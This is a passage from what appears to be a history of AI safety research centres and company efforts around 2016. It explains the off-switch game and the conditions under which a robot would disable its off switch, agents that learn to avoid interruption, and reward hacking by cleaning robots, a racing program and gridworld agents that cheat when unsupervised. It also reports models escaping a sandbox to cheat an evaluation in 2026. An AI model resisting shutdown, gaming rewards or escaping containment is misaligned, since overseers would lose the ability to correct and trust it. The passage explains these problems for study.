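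Price had co-founded CSER and led CFI, so the two centres were not rivals, but they differed in scope. CSER covered questions about AI only if they bore on catastrophe. A lawyer studying today's automated decisions, or a historian of how people have imagined thinking machines, would have been an odd appointment there. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* said the new centre would look at opportunities and challenges "both short and long term". CFI could therefore recruit people who cared about AI but had no view on human extinction, or thought the idea silly.

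Although CFI also worked on present-day AI, its publicity focused heavily on the long term. The announcement by the University of Cambridge (2015) began with human-level machine intelligence, which some researchers expected within the century, and went on to machines that might become much more intelligent than people.

In practice the work of CSER and CFI overlapped. They later ran a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, on the long-term effects of AI and on policies that might improve them. In November 2023 Cambridge put both centres, with a third called the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The university said that judging powerful technologies takes history, politics, psychology and ethics as well as technical knowledge. Oxford, which had also been deciding where to put an unusual research group, closed FHI five months later.

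Both Cambridge centres still exist in 2026. The Institute for Technology and Humanity lists Sonja Amadae, a professor of international and global history, as director of CSER and Rachel Adams as executive director of CFI. CFI is now at about the end of its original ten-year grant from Leverhulme.

### A centre for Stuart Russell

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) started in August 2016 with a five-year, $5,555,550 grant from Open Philanthropy (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). The grant was about eleven times the size of the one Open Philanthropy gave MIRI that month.

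Open Philanthropy wanted an academic centre mainly because of the people it might attract. Researchers curious about AI safety could learn about it there and might make a career of it, and those already interested could spend more time on it. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help establish the work as a normal part of AI research. Open Philanthropy had been studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and had the impression that those who succeeded very often paid for new centres.

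Russell himself was another reason, because Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks it cared about. It also thought he explained those risks well and had a good reputation. His collaborators included the Berkeley roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, the psychologist Tom Griffiths, and professors at Cornell and Michigan. Other academics could also judge this group's work far more easily than MIRI's.

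Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year, less than Russell estimated a fully funded centre could spend, which was $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Russell also had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, presumably Berkeley's share of CFI, but most of this was already committed. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the answer, which was months away and quite likely to be no.

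Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, in two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good. That is a modest expectation for a grant of this size. The forecast covers the centre's spending and reputation, which are easier to check than whether it has made AI safer.

Some of the hoped-for field-building happened. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* records a first annual workshop in May 2017. Andrew Critch, who had taken leave from MIRI to help launch the centre, became its first research scientist in March 2018. The next month Rohin Shah began publishing a weekly newsletter summarising research on AI alignment. It had started as a series of emails within CHAI, and publishing it let newcomers follow the subject without knowing anyone in Berkeley.

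Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI in 2021, with about $11 million for another five years. In late 2024, researchers at the centre, including Russell, were still publishing on the problem it had first become known for.

### Machines that don't know what people want

CHAI's main technical idea was that a machine should pursue people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and should treat people's behaviour as evidence of those preferences. This goes against the usual practice in AI, where a programmer writes down an objective and the machine takes it as given.

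A paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, published the month CHAI launched, turned the older method of inferring goals from behaviour into a two-player game for a human and a robot. Both want whatever the human wants, but only the human knows what that is, so the human has a reason to teach. For example, someone who usually reaches for a coffee cup without looking can slow down and show a household robot where the cups are if she knows it is learning from her. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described this approach as a potentially more effective way for a robot to learn a person's goals.

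This leaves much to be done, as the centre's list of possible research topics suggests. One topic was how to handle words that people use constantly but have never fully defined, such as "health" and "death". A robot told to look after a patient's health may have to decide whether that includes a painful treatment that adds three months of life, and the patient's family may not agree. Another was human inconsistency. A person who sets an alarm for six and switches it off at six has given the robot conflicting evidence about whether they want to get up then.

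### The off-switch game

A machine told to fetch coffee might resist being switched off because, as Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

Their game has a robot and a human. The robot moves first and is considering one action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action to the human and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but unlike the human, it isn't sure how good the action would be.

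Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, which is the average harm the human prevents.

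Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Write *U* for the action's value to the human. With a human who always chooses correctly, the robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of two amounts:

- E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), the good that waiting preserves compared with switching off, here 6
- E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0), the harm that waiting avoids compared with acting, here 4

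Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, both amounts are above zero and waiting is strictly better. Economists know the same result as the value of information. A free and truthful answer never makes a decision worse on average.

A conventional robot behaves differently because it treats being switched off as an interruption unrelated to the task, like a lightning strike, rather than as evidence about the action's value. If it takes that value to be fixed at 2 and expects the human to press the switch half the time, however good or bad the action is, waiting is worth only 1, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

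The Berkeley game was an advance on earlier work. The best result in the corrigibility paper from MIRI and FHI was a robot that was indifferent to whether it disabled its switch or turned itself off. The robot in the Berkeley game prefers to leave the choice with the human and has no reason to switch itself off.

### When the robot stops waiting

The proof depends on the human choosing well. If the human instead makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 5 rather than 6. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, and with a less reliable human the robot should ignore the switch. A more confident robot will tolerate less error. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it should act without waiting for anyone who is wrong more than 5% of the time. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, as here, the robot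 defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is.

A machine can be right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red button. But an overconfident machine would treat a competent adult the same way. Their paper modelled people as erring mostly when little was at stake, a more favourable assumption than a constant error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and to other kinds of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this earlier treatment represented an irrational person as someone who seeks the worst outcome, which hardly anyone does. In its own model, when people's judgement is limited, the robot still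 defers only if it is unsure what they want.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty made it defer more but produce less value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging because an advanced system would have a great many.

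Another problem is that the game lasts for only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about the action. According to the paper's conclusion, a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. In the example, a robot that could discover the action's value by itself would average 6. It would gain nothing by waiting for the human, and could do worse by waiting if people sometimes made mistakes.

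The result also assumes that asking has no drawbacks. If asking lowers the score by more than 4 in the example, the robot should just act. A car that asked its passenger before every lane change would be unbearable, so designers would have to accept some unsupervised decisions. The result also requires the robot's goal to match exactly what is good for the human. If a programming error makes the robot score the action at +10 even when the human is right to hate it, acting scores 10 and waiting only 6, so the robot acts without asking.

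Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the human knows at least as much as the robot. People worry about advanced AI largely because it may know things they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that when the robot has information the human lacks, it may go ahead without permission even if the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, somebody wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant can tell which. Running the code is worth:

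| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant always asks before running code, a user with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 and says no, while a user with version 2.0 expects an average of +2 and says yes, so this policy is worth 1 overall. The assistant can get 1.75 by running legacy code without asking, since the worst outcome is a harmless failure, and asking only about modern code, which might crash the computer. An assistant acting in its user's interest will therefore sometimes not ask.

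If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could choose correctly every time, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always leave the decision to the human if it can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange only a limited amount, can make the assistant defer *less* often, because each may now rely on the other to act in certain cases. A few extra progress reports may therefore not be enough to keep a powerful system under control.

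None of this makes the original result wrong. It showed that a machine has a reason to accept correction when it is unsure what people want and trusts that they know better. But the game assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human. That is the hardest part, and nobody has shown how to guarantee it in a system trained on large amounts of data. AI companies mostly trained their models on people's ratings of the models' answers instead. Garber and colleagues note that some researchers consider the Berkeley approach better, because a machine that learns and acts at the same time can decide when to ask a question.

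More recent work has looked for ways to make obedience depend less on such calculations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop, whose value does not depend on the task at hand. In a non-Archimedean utility, some considerations outrank any amount of others, so no amount of useful work could make up for ignoring an order to stop.

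### Stanford's hundred-year study

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) had a much broader subject than CHAI. It grew out of a 2009 meeting at Asilomar, where Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gathered experts to discuss AI's near and distant future. Horvitz found the questions too large for one study. According to AI100, he proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. Every five years, a standing committee appoints a new panel to assess the state of the field.

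Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first panel, which had seventeen members. It included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, two of the best-known sceptics about AI risk, and nobody from MIRI, FHI or CSER. The standing committee asked the panel to describe life in a typical North American city in 2030. The panel concentrated on eight subjects, including transport, health care and employment, and left out military uses of AI.

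AI100's 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, dismissed the idea of superhuman AI in a few sentences. The panel found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It said that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, or was likely to soon. In the overview, the panel went further, writing that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

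The claim about an imminent threat was easy to accept, and Karnofsky had said much the same. But a panel asked to describe cities fourteen years ahead was poorly placed to judge whether superhuman machines are possible. Its remark about them comes in a passage about films and novels and serves mostly to reassure readers. The panel also feared that a frightened public would slow AI's development or drive it underground, and so hinder safety research. ITIF had been making a similar complaint, though the Stanford panel wanted more money for research on AI's fairness, security and effects on society.

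The panel also believed that every application of AI needed years of specialised work, and that nothing like a general-purpose system existed. This was true in 2016 but a poor guide to the following decade, when companies built single models that could write software, answer medical questions and translate. The standing committee had sensibly hoped that later readers would learn from the report's failures as well as its successes.

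The second report came out in 2021, and Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* drew attention to everyday uses and abuses of AI. The third appeared on 10 November 2026. It is 127 pages long and its chair was Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). According to Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026), one of the report's twelve main conclusions is that risks once regarded as pure science fiction are now emerging. Infobae describes an example from July 2026, when two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on an evaluation. A system can do this without lasting goals, so the episode doesn't refute everything the first panel wrote, but it does make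 the contrast between films and reality harder to draw.

AI100 is still running, and Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto leads its standing committee. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) advertised a talk by Wooldridge on why experts, including the 2021 panel, had underestimated how far companies could get by making existing models larger. AI100 arranged in advance for somebody to check its predictions, which few other organisations of the period did.

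### Four small groups

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011 and brought to AI the methods that engineers use for nuclear power stations. One is the fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back to the combination of failures that would cause it. In a much simplified tree for AI, catastrophe happens if someone builds a superintelligent system, its goals are harmful, and attempts to contain it fail. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 12.5%, and halving the chance of any one step halves the total. The probabilities are guesses, but people using the tree have to say which step a proposed safety measure is supposed to affect. In 2017 Baum counted 45 projects in 30 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, and found that most did no visible work on safety.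 GCRI stayed small. Baum was still publishing on AI in 2024, when he judged that that year's language models fell well short of what an AI takeover would require, but thought later ones might not.

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace ran, collected evidence about when advanced AI might arrive and how suddenly. Its 2016 survey of researchers is best known for its forecasts, but these depended partly on how the questions were worded. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but they took 122 years to reach the same chance that machines could take over every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is made of tasks, yet the answers differ by 77 years. Quoting a single date from such a survey, as people on both sides of the argument over superintelligence liked to do, hides this dependence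 on wording. AI Impacts repeated the survey and published answers from 2,778 researchers in January 2024. The estimate for tasks had moved to 2047, and the one for occupations was still in the next century. These surveys remained its most widely cited work in the mid-2020s.

Researchers at the Foundational Research Institute noticed that a concern with preventing suffering could change the priorities of AI safety. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would kill everyone, but would have little reason to keep anyone alive in misery. A machine with almost the right goals might fill the future with conscious beings and get some important detail of their lives wrong. Efforts to align AI could therefore make the worst outcomes more likely if they narrowly failed. This argument depends on a chain of guesses and on how much weight one gives to preventing suffering compared with creating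 happiness, which philosophers have not agreed on. The institute later put more effort into studying conflict between AI systems, such as threats and extortion. In 2020 it became the Center on Long-Term Risk, which was still working from London in the mid-2020s.

The youngest of the four began at Yale in 2016 under Allan Dafoe, and overlapped with the group he had helped to start at FHI. The Yale group studied how governments would compete over AI, which agreements between them might hold, and who should decide how people use it. It moved to Oxford in 2018 as the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2021 it left the university to become an independent non-profit, with Ben Garfinkel as director, so FHI's closure did not affect it. As of 2026, GovAI, as it now calls itself, has offices in London and Washington and studies regulation, military AI and competition between the United States and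 China, among other subjects. More than a hundred people a year take part in its full-time fellowships. Former fellows and staff have worked for public bodies that help shape the rules for AI companies, including the US Senate, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, and for companies that have to follow such rules, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

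## What part did technology companies play?

Companies gave safety researchers high salaries and the chance to test ideas on some of the most capable AI systems of the day. They also made promises about oversight that outsiders could not check. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 on condition that Google set up an ethics board, but the members' names were not published. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that meant to share its work, and within four years it had a for-profit arm. Even so, these two laboratories and Google's own AI group produced some of the most influential safety research of 2016 and 2017.

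### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind had early ties to the people who worried about AI. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had studied under Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI model MIRI often criticised. Another, Demis Hassabis, introduced the company to the public in August 2010 at MIRI's Singularity Summit. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, Hassabis's real aim was to get a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. Thiel later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Jaan Tallinn, who went on to help start CSER and FLI, was another early investor.

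Google paid roughly $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported that the deal depended on an "ethics board", but said it did not know what that meant. Hassabis later confirmed the condition, according to Android Authority, and DeepMind also refused to let anyone use its technology for weapons or other military purposes. Tallinn had not taken part in the negotiations, but in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* he said that, as far as he knew, other bidders had offered more money. He thought DeepMind chose Google partly because of the board.

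When that article appeared, three years after the sale, DeepMind still would not say who sat on the board or what they discussed. Hassabis had said in January 2016 that the board existed and was mostly bringing its members up to speed. That April, the blogger pbokelly (2016) quoted an article that described the members as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and Hassabis expected to disclose their names "shortly". According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Musk hosted the first meeting at SpaceX, with Google's co-founder Larry Page and the investor Reid Hoffman among the guests, and came away thinking the board was worthless. By the end of 2015 Musk and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI, a direct competitor, which is unlikely to have made DeepMind more willing to confide in outsiders.

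The board may have had more formal power than its silence suggested. One of Hodson's sources said that DeepMind and Google signed a contract in the year before the sale, called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), if the company ever built any. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, so this account rests on anonymous sources.

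If they were right, the contract covered only a technology that did not yet exist. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, similarly said that the board dealt with AGI, which he placed 10 to 30 years away, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. Nick Bostrom defended the slow start for this reason, telling the Guardian that with a long-term problem it mattered more to do the job well than to do it quickly. That is a reasonable defence, but because the board was secret, the public could not tell whether it was working slowly or not working at all.

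DeepMind was much more open about a separate panel that reviewed its projects with British hospitals. It published the names of the members, who were unpaid and free to speak publicly. One of them, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken considered the panel window-dressing and had asked for the powers of a company's non-executive directors. The chairman, Julian Huppert, thought the freedom to speak was a more radical form of oversight than Bracken recognised. But the panel could not stop Google from absorbing DeepMind's health division in November 2018, although Suleyman had promised two years earlier that nobody would ever link patient data with Google accounts or services. DeepMind said its hospital contracts would move only if the hospitals agreed.

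By 2021 DeepMind's founders had also spent years asking Google for more independence. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the talks had failed and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research. The founders' requests suggest that they did not already have secure control of their most important technology.

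Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, and in 2025 it dropped its own pledge not to build AI for weapons. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's resignation after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. The former employee, who had argued against the contract, says it did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Still, a military contract of any kind is a long way from DeepMind's earlier refusal to allow any military use of its technology.

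### A robot that learns to avoid being stopped

DeepMind's technical work on safety has a better record. By the end of 2016 the company had a small safety research team, and Legg was its main supporter among the founders. Jan Leike came from FHI, and Viktoriya Krakovna, the FLI co-founder, joined that autumn after finishing her doctorate.

Their colleague Laurent Orseau had already written *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) with Stuart Armstrong of FHI. The paper describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. When it rains, someone switches the robot off and carries it in. Suppose fetching is worth 10, sorting is worth 6, and it rains half the time. The interruptions reduce the average value of fetching to 5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. Its owners were trying to protect it from the rain, but they accidentally taught it to avoid the place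 where they interrupt it.

The remedy is for the robot to learn as if nobody will interrupt it again. Some standard methods, such as Q-learning, already do this. Q-learning values an action by assuming the robot will make the best available choice afterwards, even if somebody then forces it to do something else. A similar method called Sarsa uses what the robot actually did next, including any interruptions, so it needs a small change. Orseau and Armstrong proved that both methods could be made safe in this sense.

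The result concerns habits that a system learns from experience. It doesn't cover a system that understands what an off switch is and reasons about it. The Berkeley researchers studied that case a few months later in the off-switch game.

### OpenAI and the argument for sharing

Greg Brockman, an engineer, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher from Google, announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, were its co-chairs. OpenAI was a non-profit, and Brockman and Sutskever wrote that having no shareholders to satisfy would let it concentrate on benefiting humanity as a whole. They said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

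The backers, who also included Thiel and Hoffman, said they had committed $1 billion but expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI later said it had received about $130.5 million in total donations, 13% of the announced sum. Musk gave $38 million of this, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

On the day they announced OpenAI, Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that they feared one company or a few people might end up with an enormously powerful AI. They thought the best protection was for as many people as possible to have one. Levy asked whether this would also help a villain. Altman answered that most people are good, so the many AI systems working for them would hold back the few working for criminals.

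This assumes that defence is about as easy as attack. That may be true of guard dogs or lawyers, but a thousand well-meaning people with excellent AI systems might not be able to stop one person from releasing a virus that an equally good system had designed. It also assumes that owners can control their systems. If nobody has solved value alignment, handing out copies only increases the number of people who might lose control of one.

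Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, made the second point within a week, in *Should AI Be Open?* He imagined a careful Dr Good and a Dr Amoral who cares only about finishing first. Dr Good is slower because she takes time to make her machine safe. She can still win if she starts far enough ahead, but if she publishes everything as she goes, Dr Amoral can use her latest results and skip the safety work. Alexander's argument is strongest if AI leaps past human level as quickly as Bostrom thought it might. If progress is slow, other people have time to respond to Dr Amoral, and Musk and Altman's plan looks much better.

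Bostrom had similar doubts. He told *Wired* in April 2016 that if a button could do bad things to the world, you wouldn't want to give it to everyone. In his paper on openness, which he finished that month, he expressed the same worry as Alexander about races between AI developers.

### What the founders wrote in private

After Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, the two sides published many of the founders' old emails. Each side chose messages that helped its case, so the published emails are not a fair sample, but they show the founders weighing the same objections.

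OpenAI's founders were thinking about Google from the beginning. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The next month he proposed that the laboratory should aim to create the first general AI, and that safety should be a "first-class requirement". He did not explain how the laboratory would prioritise safety if doing so meant that someone else built general AI first.

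Musk had also suggested the $1 billion figure. Shortly before the launch, he argued that $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't provide. In February 2016, while arguing for higher pay offers, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if a company with its philosophy won.

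Around New Year 2016, somebody whose name OpenAI has removed sent Musk Alexander's essay and warned him that sharing AI might make the world more dangerous. In the exchange that followed, Sutskever told the other founders on 2 January that as they got closer to building AI it would make sense to "start being less open". He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

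So three weeks after the launch, the founders had privately accepted a good part of the case against openness. They were entitled to change their minds about a dangerous technology, and Brockman and Sutskever had never promised to publish everything forever. But the people who joined or praised OpenAI because it was open did not know that its research director expected this to end. OpenAI first said this clearly in its charter of April 2018. To address the problem of races, the charter also promised that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it.

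The founders also distrusted each other. In 2017 they agreed that they needed far more money than donors were likely to give, and discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted control of it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk left the board in February 2018, after Altman and the others turned down his plan to merge OpenAI into Tesla, according to Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026).

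### OpenAI changes its form

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control, arguing that it could not otherwise pay for the computing power it needed. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI's non-profit board used its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Although the board had the legal right to dismiss him, it could not make the company's employees and investors accept the decision.

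In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It also removed the limit on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%.

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's original charitable purpose. It went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and on 18 May a jury of nine took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Musk complained that OpenAI had turned to making money without his knowledge, but he had said publicly in September 2020, nearly four years before he filed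 the federal case, that Microsoft had captured the organisation.

The jurors found that the claims had been brought too late. As Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains, the court had instructed them in that case to skip the main question, which was whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The verdict therefore does not settle how far a non-profit laboratory may go in becoming a business.

Other parts of the dispute were still open in August 2026. Musk and his AI company, xAI, accused OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition through their deals over investment, technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers doubted these claims because competition in AI is fierce, but she asked for fuller arguments before deciding. OpenAI had counterclaims, and she had appointed a mediator to try to settle everything. Musk had said he would appeal against the May verdict but had not yet done so. His companies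 also have an antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, about ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the trial will start on 15 March 2027. Neither set of antitrust claims will decide whether OpenAI kept its founding promise.

### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Google researchers Dario Amodei and Chris Olah published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on 21 June 2016 with four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Four of the six were also the technical advisers for Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's mathematics that year. The paper set out what they thought machine learning researchers could usefully do instead of that mathematics or alongside it.

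"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend, and uses an office-cleaning robot as its example. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward.

**Negative side effects.** A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its way. Its designers can't list every object it should leave alone, so Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing things. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and 1 more for the time it saves by going through the vase, but loses 5 for breaking it. Going through the vase then scores 6, and going around it scores 10. It is hard to decide what counts as a change. If the robot compares the room with how it looked that morning, it has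 a reason to stop people moving their chairs. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing works better, but the robot then has to predict that accurately.

A cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess can engage in **reward hacking** by switching off its camera. If its designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. One proposed safeguard was a tripwire, a deliberate loophole that the designers monitor to see whether the robot will cheat. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a very capable system might recognise the tripwire and cheat somewhere else.

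**Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. It could get accurate answers by asking the office staff about every object, but they would not tolerate so many questions. It has to learn from a few answers how to behave the rest of the time. Amodei and colleagues proposed a simple experiment in which a learning program receives its reward in only a random 10% of attempts but is judged on all of them, to see whether it can learn nearly as fast as it would if rewarded every time.

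**Safe exploration.** A learner needs to try new things. This robot may try different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. It helps to practise in a simulation and to limit experiments to places where mistakes are recoverable. For example, a drone can try odd manoeuvres high above the ground, where someone has time to take over if it starts to fall.

Learning systems often fail, while remaining highly confident, under **distributional shift**, when conditions differ from those in training. Behaviour a robot learns in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and a robot that has never encountered a pet may wash one with soap. Thomas Dietterich's project on unusual situations, which FLI had funded the year before, addressed the same weakness.

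Most of these problems were already known. Bostrom had written about machines that seize control of their own reward, and engineers had studied safe exploration for years. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made the problems look like ordinary work for a machine learning researcher. A doctoral student needed mathematical logic and an interest in ideal reasoners to start on MIRI's agenda, but could start on side effects right away by putting a vase in a simulated room and testing whether a standard program knocked it over. The experiment would produce a number that a conference reviewer knew how to judge.

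"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also mattered because it came from researchers at respected laboratories. It did not rely on superintelligence, arguing that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents and tended to make the discussion vague. A researcher who agreed with Andrew Ng that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars could still work on reward hacking.

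This leaves open whether fixes for a cleaning robot would work on a system much cleverer than its designers. The tripwire example suggests that some wouldn't. Amodei and colleagues hoped that general methods would work on both, but they had no experiments of their own to show it.

In December 2016 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Jack Clark described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program steered its boat in circles around a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players. In 2017 DeepMind's team published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of very simple test worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In one of them, a supervisor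 punishes the program for taking a shortcut but is sometimes absent. Two up-to-date learning programs took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away.

### The Partnership on AI

Hassabis said in 2016 that he wanted several companies to share an ethics board. That September, Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced a looser arrangement, the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Its interim co-chairs were Suleyman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who had proposed Stanford's hundred-year study.

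The companies said the Partnership would do research, recommend good practice and explain AI to the public, but would not lobby governments. Its subjects included fairness, privacy, transparency and the reliability of AI systems. Apple joined in January 2017, and the Partnership added six trustees from outside the founding companies, to match the six from within. The new trustees included Amodei and Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, as well as a director of the American Civil Liberties Union. In May another 22 organisations joined. Most were non-profits, including Human Rights Watch, UNICEF, FHI and CFI.

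The Partnership had no power over its members and could not inspect their laboratories, delay their products or punish them for ignoring its advice. Suleyman said it would complement DeepMind's internal ethics board without replacing it. That board was said to have authority, but unlike the Partnership, it was hidden from the public.

It was also slow to start. The Guardian observed in January 2017 that it hadn't done much, and later that year Quartz complained that since May it had done little except retweet its board members. The criticism was a bit harsh, because the organisation did not yet have a permanent director. In 2019 its researchers released SafeLife, a set of test environments for the problem of side effects, and from 2020 it supported a public database of accidents involving AI.

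Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it had seen no sign that membership changed what companies did. The Partnership continued to give only voluntary advice into the mid-2020s, when it had more than a hundred member organisations. Its 2023 guidance recommended different precautions depending on how capable a model is and how a company releases it. By the mid-2020s, governments had begun to pass laws on some of the same subjects.

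### Did the companies help?

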